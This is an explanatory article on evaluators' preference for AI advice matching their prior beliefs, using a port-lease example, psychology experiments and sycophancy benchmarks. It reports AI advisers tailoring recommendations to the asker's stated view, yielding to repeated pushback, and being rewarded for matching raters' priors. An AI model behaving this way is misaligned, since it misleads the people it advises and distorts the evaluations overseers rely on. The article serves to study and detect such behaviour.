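# Detecting and correcting evaluators' preference for AI advice that matches what they already believe

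## How prior beliefs enter the scoring of advice

Developers of AI systems that give advice use scores to decide which version of a system to release and which answers to reward in training. The scores come from evaluators, which may be human raters or automated judges. Evaluators can check some answers directly, for example by running a program against its tests. They cannot check advice on strategy or policy this way, so their own beliefs can influence the score. What an evaluator believed before reading the advice is the *prior*, which has a direction (for or against) and a strength. The *prior-agreement effect* is the change in an evaluator's score that comes from the advice matching or opposing the prior, with the quality of the advice held fixed.

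A city council, for example, might ask an AI system, the *adviser*, for a memo on whether to lease the city's port terminal to a private operator. If the council signs the lease, everyone will later see the terminal's rents, tonnage and labour disputes, but not what it would have earned under public management. Even a good decade under the lease would not show that leasing was the better option, because public management might have gone better. People therefore have to judge the memo by its evidence and reasoning, and no later event corrects a rater who scored it too high.

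This also limits how anyone can demonstrate the bias. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, reviews four ways to show that a judgment is biased. One measures how far the judgment is from the true state of affairs, which is not available in the port case. Another compares judges who hold different views; if they disagree, somebody is probably wrong, but the comparison doesn't show who. The other two are experiments in which an investigator changes a single cue in the material and checks whether judges give it more or less weight than it deserves. For advice, the cue is the direction of the recommendation, and most of what researchers know about the prior-agreement effect comes from such experiments.

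### Two faults with the same symptom

Suppose a councillor who favours leasing puts the question to the adviser, receives a memo recommending a lease, and gives it a high score. The adviser may have picked up the councillor's view from the wording of the question and shifted its answer to match. This is *sycophancy*, a fault in the adviser. Alternatively, the adviser may have written the same memo it would have written for anybody, and the councillor scored it generously because it recommended what he already wanted. This is the prior-agreement effect, a fault in the rating. Both faults leave the same record of a high score for a conclusion the councillor welcomed.

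The distinction matters because retraining the adviser does not correct a rater who marks down every unwelcome memo, and improving the panel of raters does not stop an adviser from tailoring its memos. The two problems are sometimes hard to separate in research on sycophancy, because the word covers several behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have measured sycophancy as agreement with false claims, endorsement of the user's conduct in a quarrel, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user framed a request.

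In ordinary chatbot use the *asker*, the person who puts the question, is also the rater, so both faults affect the same score. The adviser moves its answer towards the asker's view, and the asker rates the answer higher because it agrees. The exchange can also strengthen the prior belief that biases the rating. In an experiment from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An unmodified chatbot behaved indistinguishably from one explicitly instructed to supply confirming evidence. Among participants who instead received random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among users of the unmodified chatbot. The experimenters could see the damage because the task had a right answer, which the port example lacks.

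### Experiments on scientists and students

People's preference for claims that match their beliefs predates AI. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested for it in people whose training should protect them from it. In his first study, he gave advanced graduate students in the sciences weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed them research reports of low or high quality whose results agreed or disagreed with those beliefs. The students judged the agreeing reports to be higher in quality. This "agreement effect", as Koehler called it, was larger among students with strong beliefs.

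Koehler's second study used beliefs that people already held. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post that describes the design, he mailed materials to 195 parapsychologists, of whom 38% replied, and 131 skeptics of extrasensory perception, of whom 30% replied. Each scientist rated a hypothetical but representative telepathy experiment on seven-point scales. Koehler varied the result (positive or negative) and, separately, the quality of the design, including the method of randomisation and the use of blind judges. Both groups gave higher ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their beliefs. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the skeptics, but the difference was only marginally significant and, with roughly 110 replies, is weak evidence.

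*I Am Right, You Are Wrong* reports a later experiment that measured this bias using research on violent video games. About 660 people rated how convincing and how replicable they found two studies, one that found harmful effects and one that found none, and the experimenters averaged the two ratings for each study. Those who already believed in the effects gave 4.71 to the study that supported them and 3.21 to the other, a gap of 1.50 points. Skeptics gave 4.15 to the study that found no effects and 3.36 to the other, a gap of 0.79 points. Believers showed the larger bias, the reverse of what Koehler saw, so skeptics do not seem to be more biased as a general rule. Expertise does not offer much protection either. Doebel and Hassani (2023) report in a conference abstract, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, that beliefs about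 a hypothesis swayed psychological scientists more than undergraduates.

*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) offers the most detailed account of how a belief gets into a score when the rater is trying to be fair. Edwards and Smith first surveyed 112 undergraduates on political and social questions and picked seven on which opinion was about evenly divided. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students rated the strength of 14 one-premise arguments, one for and one against on each question. Edwards and Smith instructed them twice to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premise and to ignore whether they agreed with it.

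The instruction did not work. On five of the seven questions, students with firm views judged an unwelcome argument to be roughly half as strong as a welcome one, and they spent significantly longer reading the unwelcome one. In a second stage, the students had three minutes per conclusion to write down whatever came to mind, and they wrote more thoughts about unwelcome conclusions, most of them rebuttals. Edwards and Smith's explanation is that readers accept a welcome argument more or less at face value but deliberately search their memory for material that undermines an unwelcome one, and whatever they find lowers their rating. A simpler explanation, that people have more material on their own side stored in memory, would account for the thoughts being one-sided but not for unwelcome conclusions drawing more of them. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political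 Beliefs*, found the same uneven scrutiny with arguments about affirmative action and gun control.

Raters may raise sound objections to a memo that contradicts their beliefs, but they don't examine a memo they agree with as closely. MacCoun describes a 1977 experiment in which Mahoney sent experts versions of a manuscript with identical methods and different results. The manuscript accidentally contained a typographical mistake of some technical relevance, and reviewers who disliked the results were significantly more likely to spot it.

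In Edwards and Smith's study, arguments on one side averaged 3.53 across all the students and arguments on the other averaged 3.57. The averages were nearly equal, even though individual students halved the scores of arguments they disliked, because the experimenters had chosen questions that split the students into two camps of similar size. An evaluation that recruits raters without checking their views cannot count on their biases cancelling out in this way.

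### Ratings of AI advice

Experiments with AI systems suggest the same, although they were designed to answer a different question. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied advice on personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people read a dilemma in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Each then saw an AI answer that either affirmed the narrator's conduct or sided with the community, and responded from the narrator's point of view. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had modified to affirm them in half of the conditions and not to in the other half. In both experiments, participants rated the affirming answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the affirming system more and were more willing to use it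 again.

In the first of these experiments, the community's verdict contradicted the better-rated answer. Whether that answer was actually worse depends on how much one trusts the verdict, and Cheng and colleagues themselves point out that personal questions lack a ground truth. The 9% also does not isolate the effect of agreement with prior beliefs, because the affirming answers differed in content as well as direction. For example, they mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. The figure does show that agreement, together with the other differences that accompany it, raises ratings of *quality*, a term evaluation forms routinely use.

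The version of the paper published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and the same preference for affirming systems. Stanford's article about the study, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, adds that participants described the affirming and non-affirming AI as objective at the same rate. The affirming models seldom told users outright that they were right, and expressed approval in neutral, academic-sounding prose.

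Results are starker for political topics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues, 2025), people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that disagreed. They also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, though the researchers had instructed both to be one-sided. The paper reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with an unmodified chatbot, some with one instructed to validate their position, and some with one instructed to question it, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with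 1,019 people, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183, compared chatbots that supplied facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed.

Cheng's participants saw no difference in objectivity between the agreeing system and the comparison system, while those of Rathje and colleagues judged the agreeing system much more objective. The results may differ because the comparison system in the political experiments was instructed to challenge people, or because the topics were more heated. Either way, asking raters whether the adviser was biased will not reveal the effect, because it also influences their answers to that question.

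Some evidence points the other way. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) tested chatbots that adapted their stance to the user's. Several participants remarked that constant agreement made the chatbot less credible, and ten complained of weak arguments. Others took the adaptation for honest validation, especially when the chatbot's tone was neutral. Overt flattery can evidently lower an adviser's score, but agreement is harder to notice in a sober tone, which policy memos usually have.

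### The port example in numbers

A small model makes these effects easier to reason about. The adviser writes two memos on the terminal. Memo F argues for leasing and has a true quality of 6.0 on a ten-point scale; memo G argues against and has a true quality of 6.5. In real life nobody knows these two figures, and the example simply stipulates them. The score that a rater gives is

score = quality + λ × d × s

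where d is +1 for memo F and −1 for memo G, and s is the rater's stance, running from −1 (firmly against leasing) to +1 (firmly for it). The *agreement slope* λ is the number of points that a score rises per unit of agreement between memo and rater. Some of that slope may be defensible, since a well-informed prior is itself a kind of evidence; the equation only records how steep it is.

Suppose λ is 1 and the pool is 80% firm supporters of leasing and 20% firm opponents, so the mean stance is 0.6.

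| Memo | True quality | Score from a supporter | Score from an opponent | Pool average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (lease) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| G (do not lease) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.9 |

The worse memo, F, scores 0.7 points higher. A less lopsided pool could also reverse the ranking. Memo G is half a point ahead before the tilt, which shifts the gap toward F by twice the product of λ and the mean stance, so F overtakes G when that product exceeds 0.25. With λ at 1, this happens once supporters make up more than 62.5% of the pool. In the 80 to 20 pool, any λ above about 0.42 puts F ahead.

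The video-game ratings allow a rough check on whether a slope of that size is realistic. If believers count as +1 and skeptics as −1, the gaps of 1.50 points in one camp and 0.79 in the other imply a λ of about 0.57, with the remaining difference attributed to the quality of the two studies. This calculation assumes that both camps held their beliefs equally firmly, and the rating scale differed from the one here, so the estimate is good only to an order of magnitude. The straight line is also a simplification. Koehler's finding that stronger beliefs produce a larger effect supports multiplying by s. When Edwards and Smith looked only at students with moderate views, the correlations between belief and rating were in the expected direction for all 14 arguments, but most were too weak to be significant, and MacCoun describes the effect as difficult to replicate among moderates. The true curve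 may therefore be flatter in the middle than a straight line.

Suppose the raters ask the question themselves and the adviser is sycophantic, giving memo F to supporters of leasing and memo G to opponents. Supporters give 7.0, opponents give 7.5, and the adviser averages 7.1. An honest adviser that gives everyone the better memo averages only 5.9, even though the average true quality of its memos is higher, at 6.5 against 6.1. Balancing the pool does not solve the problem. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, the honest adviser's average rises to its true 6.5, but the sycophantic adviser's rises to 7.25, because every rater still reads the memo he or she wanted. Training on such scores would reward the tailoring. An even split of opinion cancels the raters' bias only if both groups score the same memos, so it is necessary to find out whether the adviser changes its answer depending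 on who asks.

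## Deciding how much agreement should count

Before correcting the agreement slope, an evaluator has to decide how much of it is a mistake. A councillor who has worked on port finance for twenty years may have good reason to expect a lease to turn out better. If a memo recommends against leasing, the memo may be wrong, and a councillor who trusts it less for that reason is using what he knows. Removing the whole slope would then throw away information.

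### Why agreement can be evidence of quality

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) argue in *Media Bias and Reputation* that readers who are unsure how good a news outlet is will infer that it is better when its reports match what they already expected. The same logic applies to a rater judging an adviser, and a calculation with invented figures illustrates how large the effect could be.

Suppose a rater believes, with probability 0.8, that leasing the terminal is the better option. A good adviser recommends the better option 90% of the time, and a poor adviser does so 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The rater doesn't know which kind of adviser wrote the memo and starts by treating the two as equally likely. A good adviser will recommend leasing if leasing is better and the adviser gets it right, or if leasing is worse and the adviser gets it wrong:

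0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A poor adviser recommends leasing with probability 0.5 whatever the truth is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

P(good adviser | memo for leasing) = 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 0.60

P(good adviser | memo against leasing) = 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 0.34

The results are reversed for a rater with the opposite prior. The last column of the table shows the same rule applied to the recommendation itself, using the 70% reliability of an adviser who is equally likely to be good or poor.

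| Rater's prior for leasing | Memo recommends | Probability that the adviser is good | Probability that the recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Leasing | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | Not leasing | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | Leasing | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | Not leasing | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The two raters disagree about the same memo even though both follow the rule correctly and neither cares whether leasing wins. Stronger priors widen the gap. A rater who starts at 0.95 ends up at 0.63 for a welcome memo and 0.22 for an unwelcome one. We should therefore expect even rational raters to show the larger effect that Koehler found for strong beliefs.

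The calculation uses only the direction of the recommendation. A rater who reads the memo has other evidence, so the prior matters less. If the memo's reasoning is four times as likely to come from a good adviser as from a poor one, the two probabilities become 0.86 and 0.68, and the gap shrinks from about 0.25 to 0.18. The case for trusting agreement is therefore strongest where raters can check the least, as is often true of advice on strategy and policy.

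### Problems with rewarding agreement

The inference is reliable only if the prior is accurate. Suppose raters think leasing has a 0.8 probability of being better at every port they consider, when it is actually better at only half of them. A good adviser then recommends leasing half the time, as often as a poor one, so the direction of a memo gives no information about its author. The raters still put the probability that the adviser is good at 0.60 if the memo recommends leasing and 0.34 if it doesn't. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less bias when consumers receive independent evidence about the true state of the world, but the port raters will never have such evidence.

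A score that includes agreement can also lead someone to count the prior twice. A rater who starts at 0.8 and reads a memo against leasing should end up at 0.63 for leasing. If a councillor with the same prior receives only the adviser's rating of 0.34 from the evaluation, he may use it to decide how much weight the memo deserves. When he then combines the memo with his own 0.8, he ends up at 0.70. His prior is counted once in the rating and again in his own view, so the memo moves him more than a third less than it should. He could legitimately use the lowered rating on a different question, such as whether to build a bridge.

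The most serious problem arises when developers train an adviser on these scores. Suppose the raters' prior is correct and leasing is better in 80% of cases. A good, honest adviser earns an average rating of 0.53, because it sometimes recommends against leasing. An adviser that is never wrong earns 0.55. One that always recommends leasing, without examining the port, earns 0.60. Training would favour the last adviser, and the raters' inference would then fail, because it depends on advisers reporting what they find. Gentzkow and Shapiro reach a similar result for news outlets, which slant their reports towards their customers' prior beliefs to build a reputation for quality. In their model, this can make everyone in the market worse off.

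### Motivated reasoning or ordinary updating

The calculation also shows that a rater who merely expects leasing to be better can give the same scores as one who wants it to be. This casts doubt on the usual explanation of the experiments on scientists and students. Psychologists often attribute such results to *motivated reasoning*, in which a person's wish to reach a conclusion affects how they handle the evidence.

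Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, argue that psychologists have been too quick to diagnose bias. When information arrives bit by bit, a prior summarises the evidence a person has already seen, and using it can make judgments more accurate. People also learn much of what they know from others' reports, and the content of a report may be the only clue to how reliable its source is. Raters with opposing views therefore need not trust the same source equally.

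Hahn and Harris accept that this can go badly wrong. They describe a simulation by Olsson in which agents revised their beliefs about a claim and about one another's reliability at the same time. Most of the agents converged on the truth, but some ended up believing a falsehood and distrusting everyone who disagreed with them. For Hahn and Harris, a tendency is a bias in the sense that matters for rationality only if it causes errors on average across a broad range of cases and some actual procedure would do better. Evaluators of port memos can't apply that test directly because they have no outcomes to check their judgments against.

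Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, consider a harder case, in which two people see the same evidence and move further apart. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found it deterred crime and another that found it did not, and both groups became more convinced of their own view. Jern and colleagues describe two imaginary participants for whom this would be rational. Alice puts the probability that the death penalty deters crime at 0.8, Bob puts it at 0.2, and each believes that most experts disagree with them. Both assume that studies usually find the truth when the expert consensus is correct, but that when it is wrong, researchers' expectations distort the results so much that a study could go either way. Two conflicting studies therefore suggest that the consensus is wrong, which Alice and Bob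 each take as support for their own view. Under these assumptions, Alice's probability rises to about 0.88 and Bob's falls to about 0.12.

The result depends on the extra belief about experts. If two people agree on how the evidence bears on the question and no other factor is involved, rational updating moves them in the same direction. Jern and colleagues do not claim that the participants in the 1979 experiment reasoned like Alice and Bob, only that the data cannot rule it out. Their example suggests asking raters what they assume about the sources a memo relies on. A councillor who believes that terminal operators pay for most port studies has a reason to discount a memo based on those studies, and an evaluator can check whether the belief is true.

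The experimental designs have a related weakness. In many experiments, participants rate identical methods that are described as leading to either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, and researchers attribute any difference in the ratings to motivation. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) object in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that switching the conclusion also changes other things that affect reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the motive. Such experiments can still show that agreement raises scores, which is what an evaluator most needs to know, but they don't establish why.

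Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tried to separate the two causes by varying the order of information. The order should not change a rational person's conclusion, but a motive introduced early can distort how someone interprets what they read next. In the first study, participants learned which party's supporters endorsed real American ballot propositions either before or after reading reasons for and against each one. As in earlier research, they found reasons that fitted their prior beliefs more persuasive, but the order had no detectable effect. In the second study, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. Those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against if they learned their side after reading the information, and nearly 12% more likely if they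 learned it beforehand.

This suggests that people who only evaluate are less prone to motivated reasoning than people who are preparing to argue, and that it is better to collect scores before asking raters to defend a position. But it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning among the port raters. Little and Nunnari could control when participants learned of an endorsement, whereas a councillor who has campaigned for leasing already has a motive before he starts rating.

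People who learn from what they read can also score it more favourably when they already agree with it. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, had 124 students rate arguments on issues such as animal testing and school uniforms. The more the students agreed with an argument's position, the higher they rated it. Yet their opinions moved, on average, towards the side they read about when all the arguments favoured that side, and their average opinion did not change when the arguments were mixed. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) likewise argues that earlier research does not justify claims of pervasive partisan motivated reasoning.

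The rational account explains Edwards and Smith's experiment less well. It explains why a rater might doubt the source of an unwelcome claim, but those students were rating only the step from premise to conclusion. A defender could answer that one-premise arguments leave much unstated and that believers supply the missing steps more readily. That may explain some of the gap, but it also means that raters cannot easily set their beliefs aside when asked. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports three further experiments in which prior beliefs affected people's evaluations of political arguments more than the quality of the arguments did.

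### Choosing what the score should measure

Evaluators don't need to settle the dispute over motives, but they do need to decide what the score should measure. It could measure the quality of the reasoning, meaning whether the memo uses sound evidence, deals with the main objections and draws a conclusion that its evidence supports. In that case, the rater's agreement with the recommendation should count for nothing, even if the rater's prior is excellent, because a badly argued memo can recommend the right option. Alternatively, the score could measure the probability that the recommendation is right. An informed prior is then relevant, and it should count once, as a separate figure that others can inspect.

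For training an adviser, the quality of reasoning is usually the safer target, because a score that includes the evaluator's prior rewards the adviser for matching it. The scores of 6.0 and 6.5 for memos F and G measure quality of reasoning. A council deciding about its port also needs to know how likely leasing is to turn out better. If it had strong independent grounds for expecting that outcome, it could rate G as the better piece of work and still sign the lease without contradiction.

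Corrections that push the agreement slope towards zero suit the first target. An evaluator can hide the memo's conclusion, recruit equal numbers of supporters and opponents, or estimate the slope and subtract its effect from each score. These methods can make scores worse when the target is the probability of being right. A rater cannot judge how likely a recommendation is to be right without knowing what it is, and recruiting equal numbers gives both sides the same weight even where most informed people have good reasons to favour one option.

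It is better to ask each rater for the probability twice, before and after reading the memo. In the calculation above, a memo favouring leasing moves one rater from 0.80 to 0.90 and the other from 0.20 to 0.37. Both raters multiply their starting odds (the probability that leasing is better divided by the probability that it is not) by the same factor, about 2.3. That factor is the memo's contribution, and an evaluator can report it separately from the prior. In practice, raters' factors will differ because they make different assumptions about sources. The factors will probably also be too small. Hahn and Harris recount experiments from the 1960s in which people guessed the contents of a bag from the coloured chips drawn from it, and generally changed their beliefs in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule required.

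Full correction loses the most accuracy when the raters are experts. Suppose two equally reliable advisers disagree about the port, and the raters' prior of 0.8 is *calibrated*, meaning that the options they give an 80% chance of being better turn out to be better 80% of the time. An evaluator who uses the prior picks the better option in 80% of such cases, while one who removes it has no basis for choosing and is right half the time. Good advice can still change the experts' minds if they count the prior once. If the adviser who opposes leasing is right 90% of the time and the one who favours it is no better than chance, the probability that leasing is the worse option is 69%, even with the same prior.

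These gains depend on the experts' calibration, which expertise alone does not guarantee. An evaluator can look for evidence of calibration on related questions with known answers, such as the experts' past forecasts of tonnage or rents at terminals that cities had already leased. A good record on those questions only indirectly supports a judgment about leasing versus public management, since forecasting one option's results is a different task from comparing it with an option nobody tried. Without even this indirect support, the evaluator has little basis for giving the experts' prior any weight.

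## Testing the adviser by varying the asker's stated view

An evaluator can test whether an adviser tailors its answers to the asker's stated view by asking the same question repeatedly and changing only that view. This is an *invariance test*, which changes one feature that should not matter and checks whether the output changes. Nobody has to know which option is better, so the test suits the port case. Evaluators can run the same test on automated judges and on models trained on ratings.

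### Running the test

The evaluator first writes a request that contains everything the adviser needs, such as the terminal's accounts, the operator's offer and the council's goals. He then makes three versions that are identical word for word, except that the asker favours leasing in one, favours public management in another, and gives no view in the third. If the request left out the goals, the adviser might infer that a councillor who favours leasing cares more about revenue than about dockworkers' jobs, and adjust its advice for that reason.

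Both statements of opinion name both options, since a language model may favour an answer simply because the prompt mentions it more often. In *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy* (2025), andrejfsantos measured this with science questions and a small model, Mistral 7B. Accuracy fell from 75% to 41% when the prompt included a user's belief in a wrong answer. It also fell when the label of a wrong answer appeared in unrelated text, for instance as the name of a shop. After adjusting for the effect of the extra text, andrejfsantos attributed about 12 of the 34 points to repetition and about 22 to sycophancy. Balanced wording has no drawback, so it is worth using even though this was a course project on a single model and the subtraction assumes that the effects add up.

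Language models often answer the same prompt differently, so the evaluator runs each version many times, in a new conversation each time. A coder then records whether each memo recommends leasing, recommends against it or makes no recommendation. The last category matters because an adviser can avoid contradicting the asker by declining to choose. The coder should not know which version produced the memo, so the evaluator first deletes phrases such as "as you suggest".

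Suppose the evaluator runs each version 100 times and every memo makes a recommendation.

| Asker's stated view | Memos recommending a lease |
|---|---|
| Favours leasing | 70% |
| None | 55% |
| Opposes leasing | 40% |

The *swing*, the difference between the top and bottom rows, is 30 percentage points. To see whether chance could have produced it, the evaluator compares it with the variation between repeated runs. The standard error of the swing is

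√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 43 points. The adviser is clearly responding to the asker's view. With only 20 runs per version, the standard error would be 15 points and the interval would stretch from about 1 to 59. Bringing the standard error down to 5 points takes roughly 200 runs per version.

The version without a stated view shows whether the adviser yields to both sides. Here the adviser moves 15 points in each direction. Results of 85%, 55% and 55% would give the same swing, but the adviser would be yielding only to supporters of leasing. All these runs concern one question, and a thousand more memos about the port would not show how the adviser handles a question about a bridge. Supporting a general claim about the adviser requires testing many questions and counting the swing on each as one observation.

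Tailoring can raise an adviser's average score when raters score answers to their own questions. In a pool split equally between firm supporters and firm opponents, the gain equals the agreement slope λ times the swing. If λ is 1, the adviser in the table scores 0.30 points higher than one that recommends leasing 55% of the time regardless of the asker's view, even though their memos have the same average quality.

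### Other ways of revealing a view

An asker can also reveal a view in how they phrase a request. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with 40 debatable yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. A language model turned each question into ten assertions, which varied in certainty (a plain statement, "I believe" or "I am convinced"), in whether the belief belonged to "I" or "the user", and in whether they affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 questions and assertions ten times. Two *language-model judges* (language models prompted to score or compare AI outputs) then rated the answers from 0 to 15 on a rubric that covered excessive agreement, flattery and three related behaviours.

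Answers to questions scored close to zero, and answers to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores also rose with expressed certainty, though most of the increase came from adding "I believe" to a plain statement, and "I am convinced" added little more. Wording with "I" produced higher scores than wording with "the user".

These results measure how agreeable an answer is, not whether its recommendation changes. Dubois and colleagues averaged over the affirmed and denied versions of each claim, whereas the port test compares them. Part of the gap may come from the rubric, since a question offers no opinion to agree with. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of the research, adds that the choice of judge affected scores much more than the topic did. An evaluator can still use the design by writing the port request at each level of certainty and measuring the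 swing for each version.

The experiment by Dubois and colleagues also suggests that having a model rewrite an assertion as a question before answering can reduce sycophancy. This lowered sycophancy scores more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and the reduction was largest when a separate model did the rewriting. A council could add this step with little extra work, then repeat the swing test to see whether the recommendations have become more stable too.

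Some advisers store a profile of the asker or can read earlier conversations, so they may know the asker's views even if the request is neutral. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 people and gave models either the conversations or a profile distilled from them. On requests for personal advice, profiles increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, with no significant change for GPT 5.1. In political explanations, the models reflected a participant's views more only when they could infer those views accurately. A test with an empty history could therefore miss sycophancy that appears in normal use.

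A profile can also change an answer by making the prompt longer. Jain and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the user. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, controlled for this in one model by replacing the user's profile with neutral text. They had the model defend a position in a debate, then told it that the user agreed or disagreed, with or without a description of the user's background and personality, and a judge compared the replies in pairs. The judge found the reply with the description more open to the user's position in 78.5% of pairs when the user agreed and 84.5% when the user disagreed. With neutral text instead, the figures were 46.4% and 50.0%, statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

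### Pushback over several turns

An adviser may give a balanced first answer and then yield as the asker keeps arguing. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, using a design close to the port procedure. They chose 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese, including one that the state should privatise its enterprises. In each five-turn conversation, a language model played a user who agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. The user kept asking for the assistant's opinion in one condition, and in the other argued with increasing force without ever asking for it. A judge then classified the assistant's final reply as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or a refusal.

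Nogueira and colleagues called an assistant sycophantic on a topic if it ended up siding with both the user who supported the claim and the user who opposed it. Across 13 assistants, the median rate was 50% of topics when users asked for an opinion and 79% when they argued. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 34% to 95% when users argued, while Kimi K2's fell from 32% to 24%.

Each combination of topic, user and condition had only one conversation, so chance produced some of these labels. An adviser that recommended leasing in a random 55% of conversations, whatever the asker thought, would be labelled sycophantic on about a quarter of topics (0.55 × 0.45) and would contradict both users just as often. Twelve of the 13 assistants were contrarian or neutral on no more than about 5% of topics, so chance cannot explain most of the high sycophancy rates.

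A more serious difficulty is that the users who argued cited facts, data and foreign examples, and good arguments should sometimes change an adviser's mind. An evaluator can test whether the adviser is responding to arguments or just to insistence by using two kinds of pushback. In one, the councillor only repeats that he favours leasing, while in the other he supplies a new fact, such as a second bidder's offer. If the adviser reverses its recommendation after repetition alone, nothing in the conversation justifies the change.

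### Telling a dispute from both sides

Askers often reveal their position by describing their own part in a dispute. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) test for this in the benchmark they introduced in *ELEPHANT*. They collected 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing cases in which the community had cleared the narrator. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other party's perspective and asked eleven models to judge both accounts, answering only whether the narrator was at fault.

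On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs. Rates ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model, with GPT-5 at 22%. The test compares two answers from the same model, so a model does not automatically score as sycophantic because its moral standards differ from the forum's. The test's main weakness is that if GPT-4o made the second narrator's conduct sound more reasonable than it was when rewriting the stories, a model could clear both parties because the facts had changed. For the port, an evaluator could avoid this by giving the model the same documents twice, once with the operator asking which side has the better case and once with the dockworkers' union asking.

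Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) pairs requests from opposing political perspectives for help with tasks such as writing a persuasive essay. The two answers should differ in content, so the test checks whether they are equally thorough and well supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers to 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

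Anthropic used one of its own models to judge its models, but GPT-5 agreed with that judge on 92% of individual pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human raters in a similar exercise. Judges that agree this often can still differ over what to count. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A port evaluator could request the strongest memos for and against leasing and compare their evidence. An adviser that builds a careful case for only one side will probably do the same, less visibly, when the council asks for a recommendation.

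### When the adviser should respond to the asker

A stated view can contain relevant information. A councillor who opposes leasing may know that the operator broke its contract in another city, or may care about jobs more than the request suggests. Either would give the adviser a reason to change its recommendation, so sycophancy may not account for all of a 30-point swing. Putting the facts and goals into every version removes much of this ambiguity, but the adviser may still treat the stated view as a sign that the councillor knows something he has left out.

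The asker's opinion may be useful evidence, and one way to allow for this is to attribute the same opinion to somebody else. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers when the prompt includes no opinion, an unnamed third party's opinion, or the user's own. If the opinion matters only as evidence, the last two should have similar effects. Suppose the port adviser recommends leasing in 55% of runs when nobody gives a view, 60% when a colleague of the asker favours it, and 70% when the asker does. Five of the 15 points could then be a response to the opinion as evidence, and the other ten to its being the asker's. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning a third party's opinion can itself hint at what the user thinks, so the comparison may understate sycophancy. It can also overstate sycophancy if the asker's view reveals goals that a colleague's would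 not, which is another reason to state the goals explicitly.

Atwell and colleagues also compare the model's beliefs with what Bayes' rule requires. They ask the model how probable a claim is, how probable a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and how probable the claim is given the evidence. The first three answers determine what the last one should be. They check whether adding the user's opinion moves the model's last answer further from that result. The method measures consistency, so it needs no right answer. Across three kinds of task, they found sycophantic shifts in several models. The shifts generally increased the error in models that already reacted too strongly to evidence, but could reduce it in models that reacted too weakly.

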